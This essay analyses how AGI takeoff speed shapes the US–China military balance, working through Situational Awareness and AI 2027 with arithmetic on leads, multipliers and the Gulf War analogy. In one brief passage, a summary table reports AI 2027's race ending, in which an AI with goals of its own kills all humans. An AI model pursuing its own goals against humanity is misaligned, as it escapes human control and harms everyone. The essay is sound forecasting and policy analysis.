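# Takeoff speed in AGI scenarios and what it implies for the US–China military balance

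## Takeoff speed and how it enters a forecast of military power

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Some forecasters expect takeoff to last months, others expect years, and some doubt there will be a takeoff at all.

Takeoff speed matters to the US–China military balance because it determines how large an advantage a head start in AI gives. A country that starts six months late is never far behind if takeoff lasts twenty years. But if takeoff lasts six months, that country has only roughly human-level AI when its rival reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

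Two widely read texts build on this point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* deals with China. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

### Compute, algorithms and automated AI research

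AI progress has two sources. One is compute, the computing power developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. The other is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that get more capability from the same compute. Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to this second source.

More compute requires chips, buildings and power, which take years to put in place. A better algorithm is software, so a company can use it almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives this difference as a reason to watch software first.

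Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work that produces algorithmic progress: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Research can be partly automated. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

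As AI systems improve, they could do more of the research that produces better systems, and do it faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But ideas get harder to find, experiments use up compute, and a large training run can take three months or more, all of which would slow this feedback loop.

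The fastest takeoff forecasts depend on a software-only acceleration, in which the loop overcomes those brakes with little or no growth in compute. In slower forecasts, the loop gets going only when AI and robots also speed up chip production and data centre construction.

### Speed and start date are separate questions

Forecasters use "timelines" to mean the date when AI reaches some milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances after reaching the milestone.

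A person can expect AGI soon and still expect a slow takeoff. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI within a few years but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Estimates of date and speed can also move in opposite directions. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, moved its expected dates slightly earlier but made its modelled takeoff somewhat slower, because it counted the time developers need to train a model before they can benefit from a better method.

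The two questions are still linked. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if full automation of AI research arrives by the end of 2027, the takeoff will probably be largely software-driven, which raises the risk that one government or company gains a decisive advantage.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, the single year judged most likely for AGI, though newspapers have often treated it as a confident date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives later medians, the dates by which the forecasters thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving: 2028 for lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for co-author Eli Lifland. A forecaster can give 2027 more probability than any other single year and still put most of the probability on later years. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose,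 suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

Writers also disagree about what to measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in a report on the site of the funder Coefficient Giving, put more weight on the period before human level, starting when AI is already hugely consequential. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that he finds the terms fast and slow takeoff "very unclear".

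Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year brings. This is probably the most useful measure for military purposes, because missiles, sensors and submarines are physical, and a takeoff visible only in software leaves them unchanged.

### The chain from a lead to an outcome

Any forecast of military power based on takeoff depends on the same five steps, even if the author doesn't discuss all of them.

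1. One country reaches a given AI capability some time before its rival. That stretch of calendar time is its lead.
2. Because AI is improving quickly, the lead amounts to a large gap in capability on any given day.
3. The leader's better AI does more and better weapons research, so its military technology pulls ahead.
4. The leader turns designs into a force that it can actually use.
5. That force, or the prospect of it, produces a political outcome: victory, coercion, deterrence or a deal.

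The calendar lead is the easiest part to observe. The *AI 2027* team's August 2026 update put China about four months behind on an index that combines many AI benchmarks, and said the true gap was probably wider. *AI 2027* had assumed a gap of about six months for mid-2026.

The scenario's August 2027 chapter gives numbers for estimating the capability gap. China is two months behind, and OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress 25 times faster than it would be with humans alone, a figure called the AI R&D progress multiplier. If that pace holds for two months, OpenBrain will do work that would have taken human researchers about four years.

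After that the story moves quickly. China's leaders conclude that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow", as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it. That sentence omits two steps between AI and military power, weapons research and building a force. Building a force involves a fielding delay, the time between having an AI that can design a weapon or operation and having a force that can use it. The delay could be very short for a cyberattack and years long for a fleet.

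The last step depends on how much superiority counts as decisive. A country has a decisive military advantage if it can defeat or coerce a rival without unacceptable loss, including loss from nuclear retaliation. A country with far better tanks and aircraft does not have this advantage if its rival can still destroy its cities. Bostrom's related term, "decisive strategic advantage", requires more than the ability to coerce one rival. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

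Governments may also act before the chain is complete. Chan and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. In *AI 2027*, before either side has fielded a superintelligent weapon, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, the source of most American AI chips, and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres. The AI Futures Project expects the race to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender".

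### The arithmetic of a lead

A single multiplication covers the middle of the chain:

technology lead in years = calendar lead in years × speedup of military research

The speedup is the number of years of military research, at the human pace, that the leader completes in one calendar year. With a calendar lead of six months and a speedup of 10, the technology lead is 0.5 × 10 = 5 years. With a speedup of 2, it is one year. Cotra describes a six-month AI lead becoming a "centuries-long lead in weapons technology". Turning six months into two centuries would require a speedup of 400.

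Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had used the same multiplication in reverse in a 2019 post, which he later corrected in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He conjectured that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has been enough to dominate the world. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks in proportion, to between 3 and 0.3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common today, so he concluded that even a gradual takeoff might give one party decisive power.

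Kokotajlo found that it was a mistake to assume the lead would last. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead. If most new ideas are open to both sides, the follower accelerates too and the lead in months shrinks. The lead holds steady only if every party keeps all its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo compares that case to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

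In the car analogy, a follower six months behind reaches every point on the road six months after the leader. So even with a five-year technology lead, the leader has any particular weapon design to itself for only six months, although it has newer designs by the time the rival catches up. Whether the lead helps depends heavily on how fast the leader can build weapons.

The formula also assumes that the speedup lasted for the whole lead. If the leader's military research ran at normal speed for the first three months of a six-month lead and at ten times that speed for the last three, the technology lead is 3 + 30 = 33 months. The formula also takes the calendar lead as given, though theft could erase most of it overnight. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both expect China to be able to steal American models unless security improves a great deal.

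### Algorithms, weapons research and factories

The formula uses the speedup of military research, but takeoff forecasts mostly estimate the speedup of algorithmic progress, and there is no good reason to expect the two numbers to match. Weapons production has a third rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a similar distinction, with separate arguments for faster AI progress, for a century of technology in under ten years, and for explosive industrial expansion.

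Algorithmic progress happens inside data centres, but even there extra labour can speed it up only so much. In the *AI 2027* scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher better than any human are running at about 50 times human speed by September 2027. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold overall, because they have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

Military research also has to wait for engineers to build prototypes, test materials and find out what breaks. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation take time. Cotra describes the classic fast-takeoff view as one in which physical technology hardly improves during the software explosion, then advances by centuries within months or less. So even on that view, the leader has extraordinary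 AI for a time before its weapons improve much.

Production is slower still, at least at first. Aschenbrenner expects robots to bring an industrial explosion, with growth rates that could plausibly reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy produces about 14% more after six months. He also expects a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade, a more than tenfold speedup. If we combine these figures with the 50-fold speedup from *AI 2027*, a six-month lead is worth 25 years of algorithmic progress, a little over five years of weapons research and 14% more output. The numbers come from different texts and are only illustrative, and a government could switch existing factories to weapons much faster than its whole economy grows. But a forecast that applies the 50-fold speedup to weapons research and production too will greatly overstate the military value of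 a lead.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, since copying software takes almost no time. This is probably why claims that a lead of months could be decisive rely on hacking. Aschenbrenner's first example is superhuman hacking that could shut down a rival's military, and Chan and colleagues name cyberspace when they describe how a modest lead could become decisive.

### The texts and what kind of claim each makes

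Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must keep a healthy lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy" and that it is not a recommendation, though they wrote two endings for it. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which sets out what they think should happen. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its core as a verified deal between the US and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, review the evidence on automated AI research and advise governments to prepare.

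| Text | Date | Kind | Military outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Argument | A lead of one to three years is decisive, even against nuclear forces; after a fast takeoff, months might be enough |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Forecast, told as a story | Race ending: the US builds up robots, and an AI with goals of its own kills all humans. Slowdown ending: the US has the stronger AI and makes a favourable deal with China's AI |
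| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | July 2026 | Recommendation | A US–China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Evidence review and policy advice | A modest lead could become decisive, and rivals might strike first |

A forecast can also be firmer in some parts than in others. According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 of its scenario because that is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". At that point, an American company has just built a superhuman coder (an AI that does the coding work of the best engineer in AI research, much faster and in many copies), and China has stolen it. The standoff between the two governments and both endings come later.

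## Situational Awareness: a short lead in superintelligence decides the balance

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* becomes less well supported as it goes on. He calculates how fast automated researchers could improve AI, but his figure for how fast superintelligence would improve weapons is a rough guess. His evidence that better weapons would decide the military balance is historical, mainly the 1991 Gulf War.

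OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore has a financial stake in parts of the forecast.

### From automated researchers to superintelligence

In "From GPT-4 to AGI," the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. The job suits early automation because it is done entirely on computers.

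*Situational Awareness* estimates the number of automated researchers from the number of chips. Its chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* projects that AI companies will own the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027. At 2024 prices, that many chips would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, this equals the output of about 170 million people thinking around the clock. The chapter rounds this to 200 million, then halves it to 100 million to leave chips free for experiments. Companies could also run fewer researchers faster, with about a million working at 100 times human speed.

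A leading company had a few hundred researchers when Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*. He expects automated researchers to provide about a million times more research effort, but he doesn't expect progress to speed up in proportion. Human researchers had been improving algorithmic efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. Ten years at that rate gives five orders of magnitude, so the same result takes 100,000 times less compute. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to achieve this in a year or less. That is a tenfold acceleration, which means each tenfold increase in effort raises the pace by only about 50% on average. He thinks this estimate is conservative.

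### The bottlenecks and his answers

The extra effort achieves so little because all these researchers would share a limited stock of compute for experiments, which Aschenbrenner considers the most important bottleneck. He argues that they could get at least ten times as much out of the compute they have. They could test ideas on small models, which by then would include models the size of GPT-4. Their cluster could train 100,000 of those in a year. They could also check code so thoroughly that few experiments failed because of bugs. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Each efficiency the researchers found would also free compute for more experiments.

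Aschenbrenner reports a good objection from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. If labour were so valuable, the academics should contribute more, so they probably lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics weren't working on language models, didn't know the companies' methods and couldn't think at 100 times human speed. This explains why academics lag behind, but it isn't evidence for his judgement that automated researchers would use compute ten times better.

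Another bottleneck is the part of a researcher's job that AI can't yet do. If AI can do 70% of the work, progress is soon limited by how fast humans can do the other 30%. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects it to cause a delay of a couple of years. In his more gradual schedule, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by three times or more in 2027–28, when it can do over 90% of the job, and by ten times or more in 2028–29. He adds that by the time AI can do the hardest part of the job, it will already be far better than people at the easier parts, such as coding.

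Ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner, who had studied this effect as an economics researcher, responds with a rough calculation. Over four years, algorithmic efficiency improved about 100-fold, while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If a 100-fold improvement lets a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next 100-fold improvement needs only ten times as many, progress sustains itself. But he leaves out the researchers' compute, which on his own trend also grew about 100-fold in four years. If much of the efficiency improvement came from that added compute, a software-only acceleration would fade sooner than he expects.

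*Situational Awareness* also argues that even if progress can't sustain itself, a one-off millionfold increase in research effort could produce several orders of magnitude of improvement before progress slowed. It concedes that there is a physical limit somewhere, since an improvement of 25 orders of magnitude would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten arithmetic operations, but argues that five orders of magnitude seem possible.

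*Situational Awareness* predicts that AI will most likely go from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems in about a year, or at most a few years. It rules out an overnight takeoff but allows for a transition of only a few months.

### From superintelligence to military dominance

Aschenbrenner expects military research to speed up more than tenfold, making a century's progress in under a decade. This estimate is separate from his tenfold speedup of algorithmic progress, which a calculation roughly supports. Situational Awareness supports the military estimate only with the idea that a billion superintelligent scientists, with fast robots to do the physical work, could do in years what people would do in a century. Aschenbrenner also allows that robots might take a few years to get going. Weapons research would then probably run below its average pace at first, when a short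 lead matters most.

Situational Awareness puts the technological lead a country needs to win at 20 to 30 years, citing the Gulf War, and says that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. If military research ran ten times faster than normal, a lead of two to three years would give 20 to 30 years of military technology, but a one-year lead would give only ten. For a six-month lead to give 20 to 30 years, research would have to run 40 to 60 times faster than normal.

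So his suggestion that a lead of "mere months" might be enough after a rapid takeoff needs a different argument. He thinks the first superintelligences might win with what they can do immediately, before anyone has rebuilt an arsenal. Besides hacking, he mentions engineered diseases and modest drone swarms that threaten every enemy leader.

Robot factories are his second source of superiority. Once machines can do all the labour, factories can build more factories without running out of workers, and he thinks growth could reach 30% a year or even several doublings a year. He imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The size of the advantage depends on the growth rate. If two countries start level and one begins growing a year earlier, its output will be 30% larger at the low rate and four times as large at two doublings a year. With a lead of a few months, factories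 would add little to the leader's advantage unless growth was near the top of the range.

Aschenbrenner extends the claim to nuclear weapons. He suggests that a country with a lead of a couple of years might use better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile left. As a precedent for missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles, though the same success rate against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through.

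The steps of his argument have very different support:

| Step | His figure | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated researchers speed up algorithmic progress | About 10 times | Chip counts, research trends and an economic growth model, plus a judgement about compute |
| Superintelligence speeds up military research | More than 10 times | Comparison with the twentieth century |
| Robots expand production | From 30% a year to several doublings | Economic growth models, not specific to weapons |
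| Better technology wins a conventional war | 20 to 30 years ahead | The Gulf War |
| The leader disarms a nuclear rival | A lead of a couple of years | A list of possible technologies |
| The first superintelligences win at once | A lead of months | A list of possible attacks |

### Was the Gulf War a victory of technology?

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991. The American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner credits technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

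In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle argues against that reading. He asks why the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its lopsided victory of 1967. Technology alone doesn't seem to explain such low losses. US Marines attacked in tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the US Army's desert training centre, American units with the newest equipment regularly lost mock battles to a highly skilled opponent using simulated Soviet-made tanks of the kind Iraq used.

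Biddle argues that the technology was devastating because the Iraqis made mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles gave no protection and showed the Americans where to shoot. Their forward posts also failed to warn of the attack, so many crews were probably out of their vehicles when the shooting began.

Biddle tested this with a computer simulation of one battle, 73 Easting. With both mistakes left in, the simulated Americans lost two vehicles. With both corrected and American technology unchanged, they lost almost 50, more than 70% of their force. With only one corrected, they lost at most five. When Biddle left both mistakes in but removed the Americans' thermal sights and air supremacy, they lost 40. So the low losses depended on both the technology and the mistakes. They also depended on American skill, since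 a badly spaced advance pushed losses above 25.

This is a serious problem for the analogy, because Aschenbrenner expects the leader to destroy a rival's forces "without taking significant casualties". If Biddle is right, a lead of 20 or 30 years produces that result only against an army that fights badly. Simulations of a single battle can't prove this in general, and other scholars disagreed. Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill would have been enough, citing the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where American tanks won at close range. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answered that the Iraqis there shot very badly. At least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between 4 and 11 hits in total, yet still destroyed four of America's best tanks.

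Biddle's own results provide the best reply on Aschenbrenner's behalf. The better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can safely make. After a few more decades of progress, defenders might have to perform better than any human army could, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at finding their mistakes. Biddle also grants that gross technological inferiority would be disabling, and that an Iraqi army with the weapons of 2091 would not have lost to the American army of 1991.

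That concession helps most when the technology gap is a century. If technology advances at ten times the normal pace, a country needs a ten-year lead to get a century ahead. A lead of one to three years would put it 10 to 30 years ahead, and Biddle's evidence suggests that with a gap of that size, a great deal still depends on how well each side fights. The trailing country would also have capable AI, and could use it to avoid simple errors like Iraq's.

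The analogy has two other gaps. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also fought with equipment it had already built and trained its soldiers to use, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would start with designs.

### How China stays in the race

Aschenbrenner doesn't think an American lead is safe. In Situational Awareness, he expects China to compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

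Situational Awareness argues that China can build enough computing power despite being behind in chipmaking. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as the A100, and the essay estimates that Huawei's version gave a third to a half as much performance for the money. Making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre, so a country willing to pay could absorb the difference. For the largest clusters, the essay predicts that electricity will be harder to get than chips, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States' entire supply.

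Better American algorithms might make up for this. Aschenbrenner thinks they could soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he considers the companies' security so poor that China could steal them. Some people doubt that stolen methods would be much use without their developers' know-how. He answers that Chinese companies already know how to run large training jobs, and that someone could pass on the key recipe in a "one-hour call".

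This is why *Situational Awareness* calls for protecting algorithms even before trained models. Its chapter "Lock Down the Labs" argues that AI companies are already developing the methods that will produce AGI, so a thief doesn't have to wait for the finished system. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, share the concern. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, close to the figure in *Situational Awareness*, and warn that theft could save a rival years of work.

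It would be worse still if China stole a finished automated researcher, because China could then start its own takeoff. If it took fewer precautions, it might reach superintelligence first.

### Why he expects arms control to fail

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to slow down would be unstable because either side could gain so much by cheating. He contrasts it with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. An agreement to cut arsenals to almost none would be less stable, because a country that secretly rearmed could quickly overwhelm the other. He argues that an AI treaty would resemble this second case if a few months' head start were enough to win.

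The argument therefore depends on a fast takeoff. If six months of cheating produced only slightly better AI, there would be less reason to cheat, and the other country would have time to detect the cheating and respond.

Situational Awareness proposes that the United States and its allies get about two years ahead, rather than seek a treaty between equals. That lead would let them pause for safety work, perhaps for six months in the middle of the takeoff. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China a deal, promising to share the peaceful benefits and not to interfere in its affairs in return for limits on dangerous uses.

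But for the lead to be decisive, China would have to let it grow without acting. Aschenbrenner himself expects a "big incentive" to disable a rival's data centres before its lead turns into missile defences or drone swarms. The more China believes his claim that the leader will be able to dominate everyone else, the more reason it has to attack early.

The deal might also be hard to enforce. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an assessment of his forecasts, points out that nuclear controls worked because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. Anyone who gets hold of an AI model can copy it without limit. Guarding advanced chips might partly work the same way as guarding uranium, though Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could make enough of them.

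### His forecasts in 2026

Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts about infrastructure have held up well. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he predicted that AI investment worldwide would reach about $500 billion in 2026 and that the largest training cluster would use about one gigawatt. *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor's memo from Tomales Bay Capital, puts that year's capital spending by just four technology companies at about $725 billion, though not all of it is for AI. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* described a gigawatt-scale site that the AI company xAI was building. It also reported that a supplier expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts of turbines running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

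He was also right that electricity would become a tighter limit than chips, and that models would improve by reasoning for much longer before answering. OpenAI released o1, its first such model, within months of the essays. He was too optimistic about revenue. He thought a company like Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that Google had not reached that level by May. His forecast that AI could do a researcher's job by 2027 is not due for another year.

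So far, events have mostly run against Aschenbrenner's political forecasts. He expected the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. As of May 2026, there was no such project and no coalition of democracies building AGI together. The US government had loosened its chip export controls, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip to China in return for a 25% charge.

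China narrowed the gap, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that it did so mainly by reproducing American methods through published papers and reverse engineering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to o1 in January 2025, on a much smaller budget than its American rivals. Better security at American companies would have done little to prevent that, so even a complete lockdown might not preserve the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

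## AI 2027: how the takeoff was calculated

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. Aschenbrenner had applied a single tenfold speedup to all of takeoff. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide takeoff into three gaps between four milestones. For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI, then how much AI would speed them up. Their median for all three gaps together is about a year. The arithmetic is sound, but most of the inputs are guesses, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

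### The four milestones

- A superhuman coder handles the coding in AI research. With 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research. That includes "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them.
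- A superintelligent AI researcher is as fast and as numerous, but much more skilled. Its advantage over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's advantage over the median one.
- Superintelligence has a similar advantage over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

"Twice" is measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the superintelligent AI researcher's work is worth nine times the best researcher's.

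Each milestone has its own AI R&D progress multiplier, which allows for time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier only compares the speed of research with and without AI, so a high one doesn't guarantee that progress will continue. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, researchers halve the cost of training a model every year and would run out of improvements after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and the improvements would run out after 18 to 37 days.

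### How long humans would take

To estimate the human-only time for a gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that a company has just reached one milestone but can't use its new AI for research. The same staff must reach the next milestone with no increase in training compute. These are their central estimates:

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
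| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10, if not zero |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 2.3 to 380 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The four-year estimate for the first gap combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of a researcher's job, and a 25% chance that it only needs new training tasks, which people could build in about two years. In the other 60% of cases, closing the gap takes about five years, either because the missing skills take much more compute to train and researchers must first find more efficient algorithms, or because training those skills requires a new scientific idea.

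For the second gap, AI 2027 uses a simple rule of diminishing returns, in which equal steps in skill require equal percentage increases in the total research ever done. It assumes that the field has accumulated about 10 years of research when AI matches a company's median researcher, and that humans would need another 5 to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This increases the total by half, from 10 to 15. The second gap is by definition twice as wide as that step, so the total must grow by half twice more, from 15 to 22.5 and then to about 34, which would take humans about 19 years.

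The same rule applies to the third gap, which Kokotajlo and Lifland judge about one and a half times as wide as the second. The rule gives about 80 years at the central values. Their simulation draws the inputs from wide ranges and gives a median of 95 years. They think the million-year upper end is probably too high, though they can imagine software progress slowing dramatically if compute stays fixed.

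The result depends heavily on the 5-year figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if it were 10 years, humans would take 60 years to cross the second gap. The same rule would give 560 years for the third.

### From human years to ten months

Dividing four human-only years by a constant multiplier of 5 gives 0.8 calendar years. The true figure should be lower because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the AI improves across the gap.

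Kokotajlo and Lifland say that they interpolate the multiplier exponentially, meaning that it grows by equal percentages over equal steps. If those steps are steps of research progress, a gap of T human-only years, over which the multiplier rises from a to b, takes

calendar years = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

The first gap takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years, the second 0.30 years and the third 0.16. The total is 0.85 years, or just over ten months, in which AI does work that would take humans alone 118 years.

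This simplified calculation uses only the central estimates, whereas the published forecast comes from many simulated runs. It still seems to match the published method. If the multiplier instead grew at a constant percentage rate over calendar time, the last two gaps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, compared with the simulation's medians of 0.3 and 0.16.

| Milestone reached | Gap before it, by the formula | Simulated median gap | Simulated median date (80% interval) | Date in the story |
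| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 0.40 years | 0.3 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 0.30 years | 0.3 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 0.16 years | 0.16 years | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The formula gives a longer first gap mainly because it leaves out the 15% chance that the gap is zero. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to 0.34 years.

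Counting from mid-March 2027, the formula puts superintelligence in January 2028. The simulated median is three months later, although the medians of the three simulated gaps add up to only about nine months. The simulated total is longer because a gap can be far longer than its median but only slightly shorter, and with three gaps there is a good chance that at least one is very long. The story's date for superintelligence, December 2027, is therefore somewhat earlier than the forecast's median, though Kokotajlo and Lifland find the story's dates nearly as plausible.

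The gaps get shorter because the multiplier grows faster than the time humans alone would need. Each gap would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but the multiplier rises fivefold across the first gap and tenfold across the second. If humans alone would need 60 and 560 years for the last two gaps, then with the same multipliers those gaps would together take almost two years instead of five and a half months.

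The value of a lead depends heavily on takeoff speed, which varies widely across the simulated runs. A tenth of them reach superintelligence within about three months, and another tenth still haven't reached it by 2100. If China were four months behind in a three-month takeoff, the United States would reach superintelligence before China had a superhuman coder. With the same gap in a ten-month takeoff, China would be somewhat past the superhuman AI researcher milestone when the United States reached superintelligence.

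Kokotajlo and colleagues give a narrower range in the story's appendix. They say the progress they fit into 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Even the simulation's range leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers. Jurkovic and Lifland explain in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* that they didn't have time to include it, so every run uses 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. By the formula, halving all four would double the length of takeoff to about 20 months, and a ceiling on the multiplier would lengthen the later gaps much more.

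Forecasts from the company FutureSearch provide a partial check on the simulation. Its professional forecasters gave medians of 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the simulation. They still expected a fast takeoff, but noticeably slower than the simulated one.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try. To estimate the overall effect, they multiply five factors:

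- The company can concentrate its compute on its most important project (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Teams can redesign their work around smaller experiments (1.2 to 2).
- AIs catch bugs beforehand and stop failed experiments early (1.2 to 2).
- Each experiment can test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5).
- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which slows research a little (0.8 to 1).

To illustrate the first factor, suppose a team has a fifth of its company's chips. Today, giving the team all of them might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could use all the chips continuously and work about five times faster.

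Together the factors give a multiplier of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5.

AI 2027 applies the same approach to the superhuman AI researcher and gets 417. It rejects this figure because it "feels too high" and instead uses two calculations based on surveys.

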